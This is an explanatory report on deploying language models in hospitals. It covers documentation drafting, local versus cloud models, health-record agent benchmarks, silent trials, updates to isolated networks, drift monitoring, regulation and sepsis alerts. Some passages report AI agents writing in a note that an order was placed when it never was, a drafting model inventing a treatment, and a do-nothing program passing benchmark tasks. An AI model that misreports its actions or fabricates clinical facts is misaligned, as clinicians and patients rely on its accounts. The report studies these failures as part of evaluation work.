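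Emergency doctors completed 92.7% of discharge summaries in April and May 2024, before Y-KNOT was introduced, and 98.0% in the same months of 2025. The tool may account for much of the increase, but there was no comparison group, and a mass resignation of trainee doctors disrupted Korean hospitals during the period.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, timed doctors writing discharge notes in a simulated record system. Six doctors wrote notes for 50 past cases manually and then, after an hour's break, edited Y-KNOT's drafts for the same cases. The median time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Some of this reduction may have come from the doctors having already seen each case. Other doctors, who did not know how each note had been written, rated the edited drafts higher than the manually written notes.

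The 50 drafts contained six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors deleted the false treatment, but the least experienced left it in. So the tool saved time mostly without loss of quality, but its safety depended on the reader noticing its errors.

Large models can also work inside the record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at the Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels. It uses an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, running on a $400,000 server. The assistant opens within the patient's record and automatically receives the patient's allergies, medications and recent notes. Over five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find or summarise information and draft notes. This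 is evidence that clinicians find the assistant worth using, but the team did not measure time saved or effects on patients.

### Local models against cloud models

A small local model can outperform a large cloud model on a narrow task. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested whether models could recognise when a radiology report rules something out, as in "no evidence of fracture". Software that misses the "no" raises false alarms. On a measure where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 and the open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.957. Much smaller models that the team trained on 4,200 hand-labelled reports scored 0.982 to 0.985. Their advantage might shrink at another hospital, since the training and test reports came from the same three sites.

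Cloud models have done better than local ones on open-ended questions. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, wrote 100 imaginary cases about the dyes that patients receive before some scans. A radiologist who didn't know which model wrote each answer ranked three cloud models above a local model with 11 billion parameters. All three stayed ahead after the team gave the local model reference documents, although it then came close to the weakest cloud model.

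In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking at an orthopaedic hospital in Zurich. They gave four models 20 invented questions from patients recovering from surgery, and four surgeons scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 0.949 out of 1 and GPT-5 averaged 0.937. Of the two local models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS averaged 0.873 and the Swiss model Apertus 0.693. The surgeons flagged harmful content in 9 of Apertus's 20 answers, but very rarely in the other models' answers.

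In the Zurich test, the gap between the two local models was nearly three times the gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5. A hospital that keeps its data in-house can therefore lose more performance by choosing the wrong local model than by giving up cloud models. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both comparisons, and neither comparison involved real patients.

The research group Epoch AI provides a more current and general estimate by combining many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September. None of these tests was medical.

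A hospital is further behind the best closed models than its own model was at release, because installing and approving a model takes time. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and reached Hokkaido's hospital network in September. If it was already about four months behind when it came out, doctors there started about nine months behind.

Newer open-weight models may also need more memory than the hospital has. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a commentator's blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Stored as compactly as K2.6, it would need roughly 1,600 gigabytes of memory, but Hokkaido's eight processors have 1,128 in total. The hospital would have to buy more hardware, compress the model further or choose a smaller one.

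Local models can also cost more. Grünig estimates 150 euros per million tokens at Magdeburg, about ten times the price of a public cloud service. That figure seems to be based on a server generating one answer at a time, at 25 tokens a second. A server that handles many requests together, as Hokkaido's can, should cost considerably less per token unless it sits idle most of the day.

### Medical knowledge that goes out of date

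A model learns nothing after its training ends. Suppose a drug regulator warns in November that a common antibiotic is dangerous when taken with a certain heart medicine. A cloud assistant with web search could find the warning the same day. A model in a closed network, trained the previous winter, would keep describing the combination as safe until someone gave it the warning.

The search tool accounts for this difference, since a cloud model without one would make the same mistake. None of the four models in the Zurich comparison had web access, and the surgeons rated GPT-OSS about as up to date as the two cloud models. They rated only Apertus lower.

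Local documents can make up for part of the loss. In the contrast-dye study, the 11-billion-parameter model gave unsafe or invented advice in 8% of cases without reference documents and in none with them. In one case, it first suggested 5 to 10 millilitres of dye for a three-year-old weighing 15 kilograms, but with the documents it gave the correct range of 22.5 to 30 millilitres. It also answered in under three seconds on average, faster than any of the cloud models.

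Saint-Luc does something similar for medical research: it copies selected parts of PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, onto its own system, and the model searches the copy. This also keeps the search terms private, since a detailed query about a rare disease could identify a patient. The hospital could not do the same with UpToDate, a subscription service that summarises evidence for doctors, because the service's terms do not allow automatic processing. That restriction would apply to a cloud model too.

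A local copy stays current only if staff update it. At Hokkaido, updating a guideline only requires replacing a file, but someone has to know that a new edition exists. Staff can also introduce errors when they convert documents. After the evaluation, the Hokkaido team found such an error in its own collection, and the answer expected of the model matched the faulty copy. Drug warnings are probably the easiest material to keep current. They are short and come from a few official sources, so a pharmacist could load them by hand every day, which would be impossible for the whole medical literature.

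Specialist tools from outside companies are harder to replace. If a company offers its scan-reading software only as a cloud service, a closed hospital must persuade it to supply a version that runs locally, or do without. Records from other hospitals also require an outside connection. Saint-Luc's assistant fetches up to ten recent letters and reports through a Brussels network that links healthcare providers. A stricter design would remove that connection, and the model might then not receive the record of an allergy noted at another hospital.

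## How an isolated system is tested, updated and checked for decline

Suppose a hospital runs Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that Hokkaido uses, inside a closed network. So far the model has answered questions and summarised files, and now the hospital wants it to draft orders in the health record system. The model's developer cannot see into the network, so the hospital has to do nearly all the work of testing whether the model can do this safely, installing newer versions, and checking whether its accuracy falls.

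### Practice on a simulated record

A simulated record system lets an agent make mistakes without harming patients. It works like the real one but holds invented or de-identified records. The best known, MedAgentBench (2025), contains 300 tasks written by doctors and the records of about 100 real patients, with their identifiers and dates changed. One task requires the agent to look up a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order a replacement dose and a blood test for the next morning.

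The agent reads the records through FHIR, a standard format that commercial record systems use to exchange data. When it sends an order, the benchmark checks only that a computer could read the message, replies that the order succeeded and leaves the record unchanged. A grading program then checks whether the order was correct. Nobody has to reset the records between tests, so the tests are easy to repeat.

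The benchmark's automatic reply hides some failures. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's record server, which created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. Agents sometimes used the wrong address, and the benchmark still replied that the order had succeeded. A real record system would have returned an error, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would notice a rejected order and correct it.

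An agent could also pass many of the benchmark's tasks by doing nothing. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looked nothing up and ordered nothing. It passed 41.7% of the 600 tasks in the first two versions of MedAgentBench, because many of the patients needed no treatment. The same program passes 8.9% of the tasks in the team's corrected version, MedAgentBench-v3.

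### Reading a record and changing it

In the original test, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 85% of the tasks that only read the record and 54% of those that could require a change to it. Overall scores are now much higher. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues (2026) reached 91% overall with GPT-4.1, mainly by giving it clearer instructions and ready-made tools for searching and ordering, so it no longer had to write raw web requests.

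Newer models do about as well or better. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.7% for Kimi K2.6. It gives no separate scores for reading and writing, but reports that Kimi K2.6 failed mainly on writing. The model often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code, so the record system rejected the order. Extra training on synthetic examples, along with a correction to the test set-up, raised its score to 97.3%.

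On MedAgentBench-v3, GPT-5.5 passed 93.3% of the tasks that required no action and 77.3% of those that required action. The second group includes look-ups, so the gap does not measure only writing to the record. GPT-5.5 also failed every task in two categories that required an exact code for a drug or service. Hospitals could probably prevent many such failures by giving the agent their own lists of codes.

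Scores are much lower on a harder test, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which has 100 tasks adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each task takes 27 tool calls on average, and the agent has to find the relevant data, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note. The orders go into the test record, where a program checks them. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, and Kimi K2.6 completed 17%.

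About half of the failed steps were clinical reasoning errors. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at placing orders, the most common reason was that the model described the right action in its note but never created the order, so a doctor who read only the note would wrongly think the patient's scan was booked.

*HealthAgentBench*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests newer models. Its tasks involve reading and analysing data, such as finding errors in records or correcting X-ray reports, and none involves placing an order.

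| Test | Model | Tasks that only read | Tasks that can change the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85% | 54% |
| PhysicianBench | GPT-5.5 | None in the test | 46% |
| PhysicianBench | Kimi K2.6 | None in the test | 17% |
| HealthAgentBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | None in the test |
| HealthAgentBench | GPT-6 Astra | 51% | None in the test |

The tests differ too much in difficulty to compare rows from different tests. Current closed models would probably beat GPT-5.5 on PhysicianBench, but that would not help a hospital whose server runs Kimi K2.6. Kimi's score of 17% is a good reason to start with one simple type of order instead of whole consultations.

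### Repeated runs and broken tools

A model that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks in one attempt but only 28% in all three attempts. For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 17% and 5%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the orders two small open-weight models placed when given the same 50 tasks five times each, with nothing changed between runs. Under a setting that allows random variation, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 the clinical content changed, such as the dose or type of test. Larger models are probably more consistent, but the PhysicianBench results suggest that they have the problem too.

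Turning off random variation in a model's answers helps less in a hospital than in a laboratory. With it off, both models gave the same answers every time if the server handled one request at a time, but some answers changed when it handled other requests alongside, because the server then groups its calculations differently. A hospital should therefore repeat each test several times, on a server as busy as the one it will use in practice.

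It should also introduce faults on purpose. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight models faulty tools that returned old data, another patient's data or no reply. The models failed 32% to 68% of these tests, on tasks they had solved when the tools worked.

The most dangerous fault is a lost reply. An agent orders an antibiotic, the record system saves the order, but the confirmation never arrives. In 60 such tests, one model, Qwen3-8B, created 51 duplicate orders when it followed a rule to send the order again. A program that first checked whether the order was already in the record created none. But when the saved order was slow to appear in the record, models with the checking program failed all 60 tests. A hospital would have to measure that delay in its own record system before relying on such a check.

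### Silent trials

A silent trial shows how a model performs on current admissions, which simulated patients cannot show. The model runs on live data while staff hide its output from everyone who gives care. Before the trial starts, the team decides what counts as a correct answer and sets the model's alert threshold. The software stores each prediction with the time, and the team later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients.

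Live data may differ from the data used to develop a model, and a silent trial reveals this before anyone relies on the model. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. In development, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random infant with a blockage above a random infant without one, was 0.90. In the silent trial, where nobody treated infants based on its predictions, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages and the proportions with the left or right kidney affected had changed, and the images arrived in a different format. After the team corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

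Silent studies are becoming more common. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the NHS that hid the AI's findings from radiologists and clinicians. The team used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety case, a document in which an NHS organisation explains why a system is safe to use. In the United States, a silent study usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the review board must still decide whether the software is a medical device.

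There is no agreed standard for running a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how hospitals oversee AI after release, cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found no formal guidance on silent trials and found that researchers name and report them in many different ways. If a supplier says it ran a silent trial, the hospital should ask how long it lasted, who confirmed the diagnoses and whether anyone changed the model during the trial.

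A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond, because they never see the output. The team can work out, for example, that an alert would have come two hours before the doctor acted, but not whether the nurse would have believed it, or would have ignored it after twenty false alerts earlier in the week. The team also can't tell whether a doctor would have signed a wrong draft order.

Treatment can also make the model look less accurate than it is. If a doctor spots an infection early and treats it, the patient may never become ill enough to meet the trial's definition, and the model's correct warning then counts as a false alarm.

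A silent trial can properly judge only the first step of an agent that works in several steps. If the agent would have ordered a scan on Monday and the doctor did not, there is no scan result to guide the agent's next order. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials as preparation for randomised trials, in which clinicians see the output and researchers measure what happens to patients.

### Moving an update across the boundary

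Before installing a better model, the hospital should decide which changes count as a new version, because even small ones can have surprising effects. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues added a note to their agent's instructions about what to do when a patient had no result for HbA1c, a diabetes test. The agent then also stopped making an unrelated mistake with potassium orders. Another note might have an equally unexpected effect that does harm.

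Changing how a model is compressed can have similar effects. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen3-4B with less compression, it no longer sent orders to the wrong address, but it left out orders on some runs in 12 of 22 tasks, compared with 4 of 20 before. It is therefore safest to treat a new prompt, tool or compression setting as a new version, even when the model has the same name.

Staff download the new files on an internet-connected computer outside the clinical network. They calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the one the developer published. This catches a damaged download but may not catch an attack, since someone who could replace the file on the developer's website could probably replace the hash too. A digital signature gives stronger protection because only the holder of the developer's secret key can produce it.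 If the developer does not sign its models, the hospital can check and sign the files itself, then set the isolated server to reject any file without that signature.

Files in some model formats can run hidden code when a program opens them, so the hospital should accept only formats that store plain numbers. A valid signature shows only where the file came from, so the new model could still perform worse than the old one.

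The files then cross the boundary, on a drive or over a one-way inward link, to a staging server, a separate machine that resembles the live one but cannot reach live records. Staff repeat the simulated tasks and network tests there and compare the results with the old version's. Nowak and colleagues kept the security design in Bonn separate from the choice of model, so the same network tests apply whichever model the hospital installs. If the new version passes, it can run silently on live data for a few weeks before it takes over.

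A hospital with one large server may struggle to test a new version while the old one stays in use. Two versions of Kimi K2.6, at nearly 600 gigabytes each, would not both fit in the memory of Hokkaido's processors. The hospital would have to buy or borrow a second server, or take the assistant offline during the tests.

After the switch, staff keep the old version so that they can go back to it. They need to keep the model, the programs that run it, the settings, the instructions and the reference documents. They should also practise going back, since an old model may not work with a newer version of the record system. If the update fixed a security flaw, going back restores the flaw.

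In return for this work, the hospital gets a model on its own server that stays the same until the hospital changes it. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies update their closed models for a general audience and retire old versions within months, so clinics have to validate their tools again. The drawback of a local model is that security fixes arrive late and its medical knowledge goes out of date.

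Hospitals can reduce that drawback by updating different parts on different schedules. They could fix a flaw in the web server within days, after running the automated network tests and briefly checking that the model still answers as before. Drug warnings loaded as documents would need only a few test questions to confirm that the model finds them. Only a new model needs the full cycle. A hospital that updates everything only once a year gives attackers months to exploit publicly known flaws.

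### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's accuracy after release because patients, practice or data have changed, even if the model stays the same. A laboratory might buy a new analyser that gives slightly higher readings, or surgeons might send patients home sooner, so those left on the ward are sicker. Rerunning the simulated tasks would not reveal the drift, because neither the model nor the test patients have changed.

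Isolation makes drift harder to detect. A company that hosts one model for fifty hospitals might notice that alerts had suddenly doubled at several of them. It would still need those hospitals to tell it which patients had really been infected, but it would know which hospitals to investigate. An isolated hospital sees only its own patients, and may have too few serious cases to tell a real decline from chance.

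Take a model that warns of serious infections. When the hospital installed it, its sensitivity was 80%, which means that it caught 80 of every 100 infections. The hospital wants to know if sensitivity has fallen to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. A standard formula gives the number of confirmed infections it needs:

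n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The test is one-sided because only a fall matters here. At five confirmed infections a week, the hospital needs about 22 weeks to collect enough cases. In that time, a model with 70% sensitivity would miss about 33 infections, 11 more than it would have missed before the decline. Ten such hospitals with the same model could pool their results and have enough cases in just over two weeks.

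Smaller declines take far longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 419 cases, which would take one hospital more than a year and a half to collect and ten hospitals together about eight weeks.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the hospital tests the model once, after collecting all the cases. If staff ran the same test every week and reacted to the first bad result, they would get many more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs methods designed for repeated checks. The figures also assume that somebody finds the infections the model missed. If doctors investigate only the patients it flags, the missed cases are left out of the count and the model's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

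Pooling works when the decline affects every hospital, for example because a new strain of bacteria causes different symptoms, but it can hide a local problem. If sensitivity falls to 70% at one of the ten hospitals and stays at 80% at the rest, the pooled figure falls only to 79%. Detecting that one-point drop would take about 10,000 cases, or nearly four years. The hospital with the new analyser would find the problem sooner from its own 22 weeks of data, so each hospital also needs to keep its own count.

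A program can detect some warning signs without confirmed cases by checking every day whether patients' ages, the share of missing results, the format of the images or the number of alerts has changed. This check could have detected the new image format in the kidney study as soon as the images arrived. The team would then have had reason to test whether accuracy had fallen, which the format change alone would not have shown.

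### Sharing counts without sharing records

Hospitals can pool results without exchanging patient records. Each hospital could send a coordinator a few numbers every month: the model's version, the number of patients it monitored, the number of alerts it raised, the number of confirmed infections and how many of those the model caught. A member of staff could read these from a screen inside the closed network and type them into a form on an ordinary office computer. A one-way outward link could also send them automatically.

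The hospitals have to agree on what counts as an infection and how early an alert must come for the infection to count as caught. Otherwise "80% of infections caught" may mean different things at different hospitals. They should also avoid breaking the numbers down too finely, because reporting a single infection on a small children's ward could identify the child.

If hospitals do not want the coordinator to see their individual results, they can disguise them. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. The individual figures the coordinator receives are meaningless, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. The coordinator can then no longer see which hospital is doing badly, so for most groups, plain monthly totals from each hospital, shared under a written agreement, would probably be more useful.

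Few hospitals seem to do anything this systematic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for ownership, reporting and retirement of models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire them in routine practice.

### Legal duties that isolation does not remove

In the United States, a manufacturer often needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan can allow the model to differ from one hospital to another. A change outside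 the plan, such as using an infection model to choose antibiotics, may need a new application.

These plans suit isolated hospitals fairly well because they specify the tests before the update exists. A hospital could ask for the test protocol and repeat parts of it on its staging server. But the plan belongs to the manufacturer, so it does not authorise a hospital to retrain the model on its own patients' data or require the hospital to install updates promptly. All of this applies only if the software is legally a medical device. For software that advises clinicians, that depends on four criteria in US law.

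An offline device can still be a "cyber device" under US law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines this as a device that contains software, has "the ability to connect to the internet" and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. In its guidance, the FDA interprets "ability" broadly to cover unintended connections and hardware such as USB and Ethernet ports. A server unplugged from every outside network still has those ports, so it almost certainly qualifies.

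The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, provide regular and urgent updates, and list the device's software components. These duties fall on companies that apply to the FDA to market a device, so they would not normally cover a chat page that a hospital built for its own staff. The manufacturer of a purchased device must produce the fix, but someone at the isolated hospital still has to carry it to the device.

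If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, a US hospital must itself report this to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. With an isolated system, the hospital may hold the only copy of the logs of what the software did.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on how their devices perform throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents to the authorities. If a manufacturer can't connect to an isolated device, the purchase contract should state what data the hospital will export and how often. A hospital that makes a device for its own use under the regulation's in-house exemption must review its clinical experience with the device and correct any problems.

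The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. These systems must meet the rules on human oversight and record events automatically. Providers must run a system to monitor them after sale. Hospitals using them must watch how they perform, tell the provider about risks, and keep any logs the hospital controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. These duties start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

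The six-month rule could conflict with privacy limits like Bonn's 30 days for stored chats. Bonn's text assistant may never count as high-risk, but a system that drafts orders might. A hospital could delete the conversation and keep a separate event log with the time, the model version, the records the software opened and the draft it produced. That log would still contain patient data, so it would need its own access rules and deletion date.

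## How AI watches patients when it can only raise an alarm

The surgical patient whose heart rate rose to 118 in the night got a suitable antibiotic because every step between the bedside monitor and the doctor's signature worked. Software handled the first steps and people handled the rest. A delay or mistake at any step can cancel the benefit of the others. A hospital that lets software monitor patients but not treat them therefore depends on its night staffing and its phones as well as its model.

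### From the reading to the treatment

Monitoring software needs no clinical authority to read data, score and rank patients, notify staff, call again when nobody answers, or prepare a draft order. None of these actions changes a patient's treatment, although the law may still class software that analyses continuous signals as a medical device.

| Step | What the software can do by itself | How the step fails |
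|---|---|---|
| Readings | Collect heart rates, blood results and nurses' notes | A sensor falls off, or a nurse enters a reading late |
| Cleaning | Reject impossible values, match readings to patients, mark gaps | A program fills a gap with a normal value |
| Risk score | Estimate each patient's risk and rank the ward | The model was trained on a different kind of patient |
| Threshold | Compare the score with a limit the hospital has set | A low limit floods staff with alerts; a high one delays them |
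| Alert | Notify a named nurse and show the readings behind the score | The phone is out of range, or the nurse has gone home |
| Acknowledgement | Record who answered, call again, then call someone senior | Someone taps "seen" and forgets |
| Bedside check | Prepare a summary of the record and a checklist | Nobody is free, or nobody believes the alert |
| Treatment | Prepare a draft order | Nobody with authority to sign is available |

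Monitoring often fails at the first step, getting current readings to the software. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* describes a system whose bedside sensors send readings wirelessly to a server, which can follow 200 patients and send alarms to smartphones. On a ward without such sensors, a nurse measures each patient every few hours and may type in the numbers much later. The software then scores the patient's condition as it was an hour ago. Late and inconsistent charting is one reason common warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of deteriorations, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*.

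An alert must also reach a person. Phone apps usually receive notifications through Apple's or Google's servers, which a closed network blocks. The hospital therefore needs pagers or an app that connects directly to its own server. Even then, alerts may not reach a doctor at home.

If the nurse does not answer an alarm within, say, five minutes, the software can call the nurse in charge, and then the rapid response team, a group trained in critical illness who go to patients on ordinary wards. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains that when rapid response systems fail, it is mostly because they depend on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. Automatic calls to senior or remote staff provide a backup. The software should keep calling until someone records a bedside check, because a tap on a phone shows only that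 someone saw the message.

### Why most alerts are false

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. The software has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Its specificity is 90%, which means that it correctly raises no alert for 90% of the 980 stable patients. The other 98 get false alerts. Of the 114 alerts, 16 are right, or 14%:

share of alerts that are right = (0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14

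Most alerts are false because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1, and even a small error rate among the stable patients produces many false alerts.

| System | True alerts | Missed patients | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Better model: 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
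| Original model with a higher threshold: 60% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| Original model on a sicker group, where 100 of 1,000 deteriorate | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |

Raising the threshold would cut false alerts, but the system would also miss more patients, as in the third row. To get from the first row to the second, halving the false alerts without missing anyone else, a hospital needs a better model or better data. The last row shows why the same software can seem useful in a high-dependency unit and useless on a general ward.

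### What false alerts do to attention

If each bedside check takes ten minutes, responding to the original system's alerts takes 19 hours of nursing time per 1,000 patients, with more than 16 of those hours spent on stable patients. With 95% specificity, the total falls to about 11 hours. False alerts also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding because most alarms have been false. For example, a nurse who has answered six alerts and found every patient stable has good reason to finish giving out medicines before answering the seventh.

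Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive system less useful. If nurses reach half of the flagged patients in time, the original system helps at most 8 of the 20 who deteriorate. A system with 65% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag only 13 of them, but it would raise 29 false alerts instead of 98. If nurses trusted it enough to reach 90% of flagged patients in time, it would help about 12. These response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own and should consider them when choosing the alert threshold.

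Better sensors can sometimes reduce alarms without missing more patients. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* compared a radar system that detects patients getting out of bed with the usual pressure mat. The radar gave fewer warnings, and fewer patients fell while leaving their beds. The trial was not randomised, because staff had to put patients wherever a bed was free.

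### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, has been the main test of hospital alerts. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 an outside validation found that the model missed about two thirds of patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in evaluations elsewhere.

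One likely weakness was the model's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she learns little from the alert.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

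The threshold needed to catch that 60% was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed far more cases. A hospital can find its own threshold in a silent trial.

The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate. It could also hide a patient's further decline, so a hospital might let a sharp rise in the risk score trigger a new alert during that time.

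More than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, even though the second had been available for almost three years.

### TREWS and the need for a prompt response

TREWS, another sepsis system, became known through a 2022 study at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins University. According to the certification company AI CERTs, the study covered nearly 591,000 hospital visits and linked a response within three hours to an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths. Nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response, so differences in the patients or in ward staffing may explain part of the reduction. The study supports using TREWS where clinicians respond promptly, but it does not show that installing the software alone reduces deaths.

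The FDA cleared the system, which Bayesian Health sells, in April 2026. The FDA (2026) summary describes a test on 7,732 visits to four hospitals, where about 3% of patients had sepsis. The system flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis cases around the time of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%. This missed the company's target, which required the low end of the margin of error to exceed 80%. Specificity was 89.5%. The FDA cleared the system anyway, based on its overall performance.

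These figures are close to those in the invented example, and the result is similar, with 11.7% of the flags correct. About 19% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The figure per flag is lower because some patients were flagged repeatedly. The device only displays "Sepsis Risk High" in the record, along with the factors behind the warning, and clinicians may not rely on the flag alone. The cleared version is a cloud application, which a hospital with a closed network could not use as it stands.

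### Whether anyone can act in time

An alert can help only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. In the test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the median alert for correctly flagged patients at Emory came 1.9 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, it came 10.3 hours before. Clinicians often suspected sepsis before patients met the criteria. The median alert came 1.4 hours before their first relevant order, such as a blood culture or an antibiotic, at Emory and 3.4 hours before it in Oregon.

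A busy night could use up Emory's 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes. The nurse, who is with another patient, might see the alert after 20 minutes, reach the bedside 15 minutes later, and take 10 minutes to examine the patient and call the doctor. The doctor, who is covering four wards, might take 45 minutes to arrive and another 10 to examine the patient and sign the order. If the ward then takes 20 minutes to prepare and give the antibiotic, treatment would start two hours after the alert, six minutes after the patient would have met the criteria anyway. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

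Software could shorten this delay without treating anyone, by alerting the doctor at the same time as the nurse and having a draft order and a list of allergies ready when the doctor arrives. The doctor would still need time to examine the patient and see her other patients. A model that predicted sepsis half an hour earlier would help, but a second night doctor would also help, and might help this ward more.

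### The Penda Health studies in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its software, AI Consult, reviews consultations in the background. Whenever the clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a cloud model from OpenAI. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a comment the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still decides what to do.

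Penda had to adjust the timing and number of alerts. It first considered having the software comment when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable reversing it. In a later test version, acknowledging one red alert triggered another review of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Engineers fixed this loop before the tool went live.

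*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visit notes without knowing who had used the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

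The alerts did little at first. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as among clinicians for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, small enough to be chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

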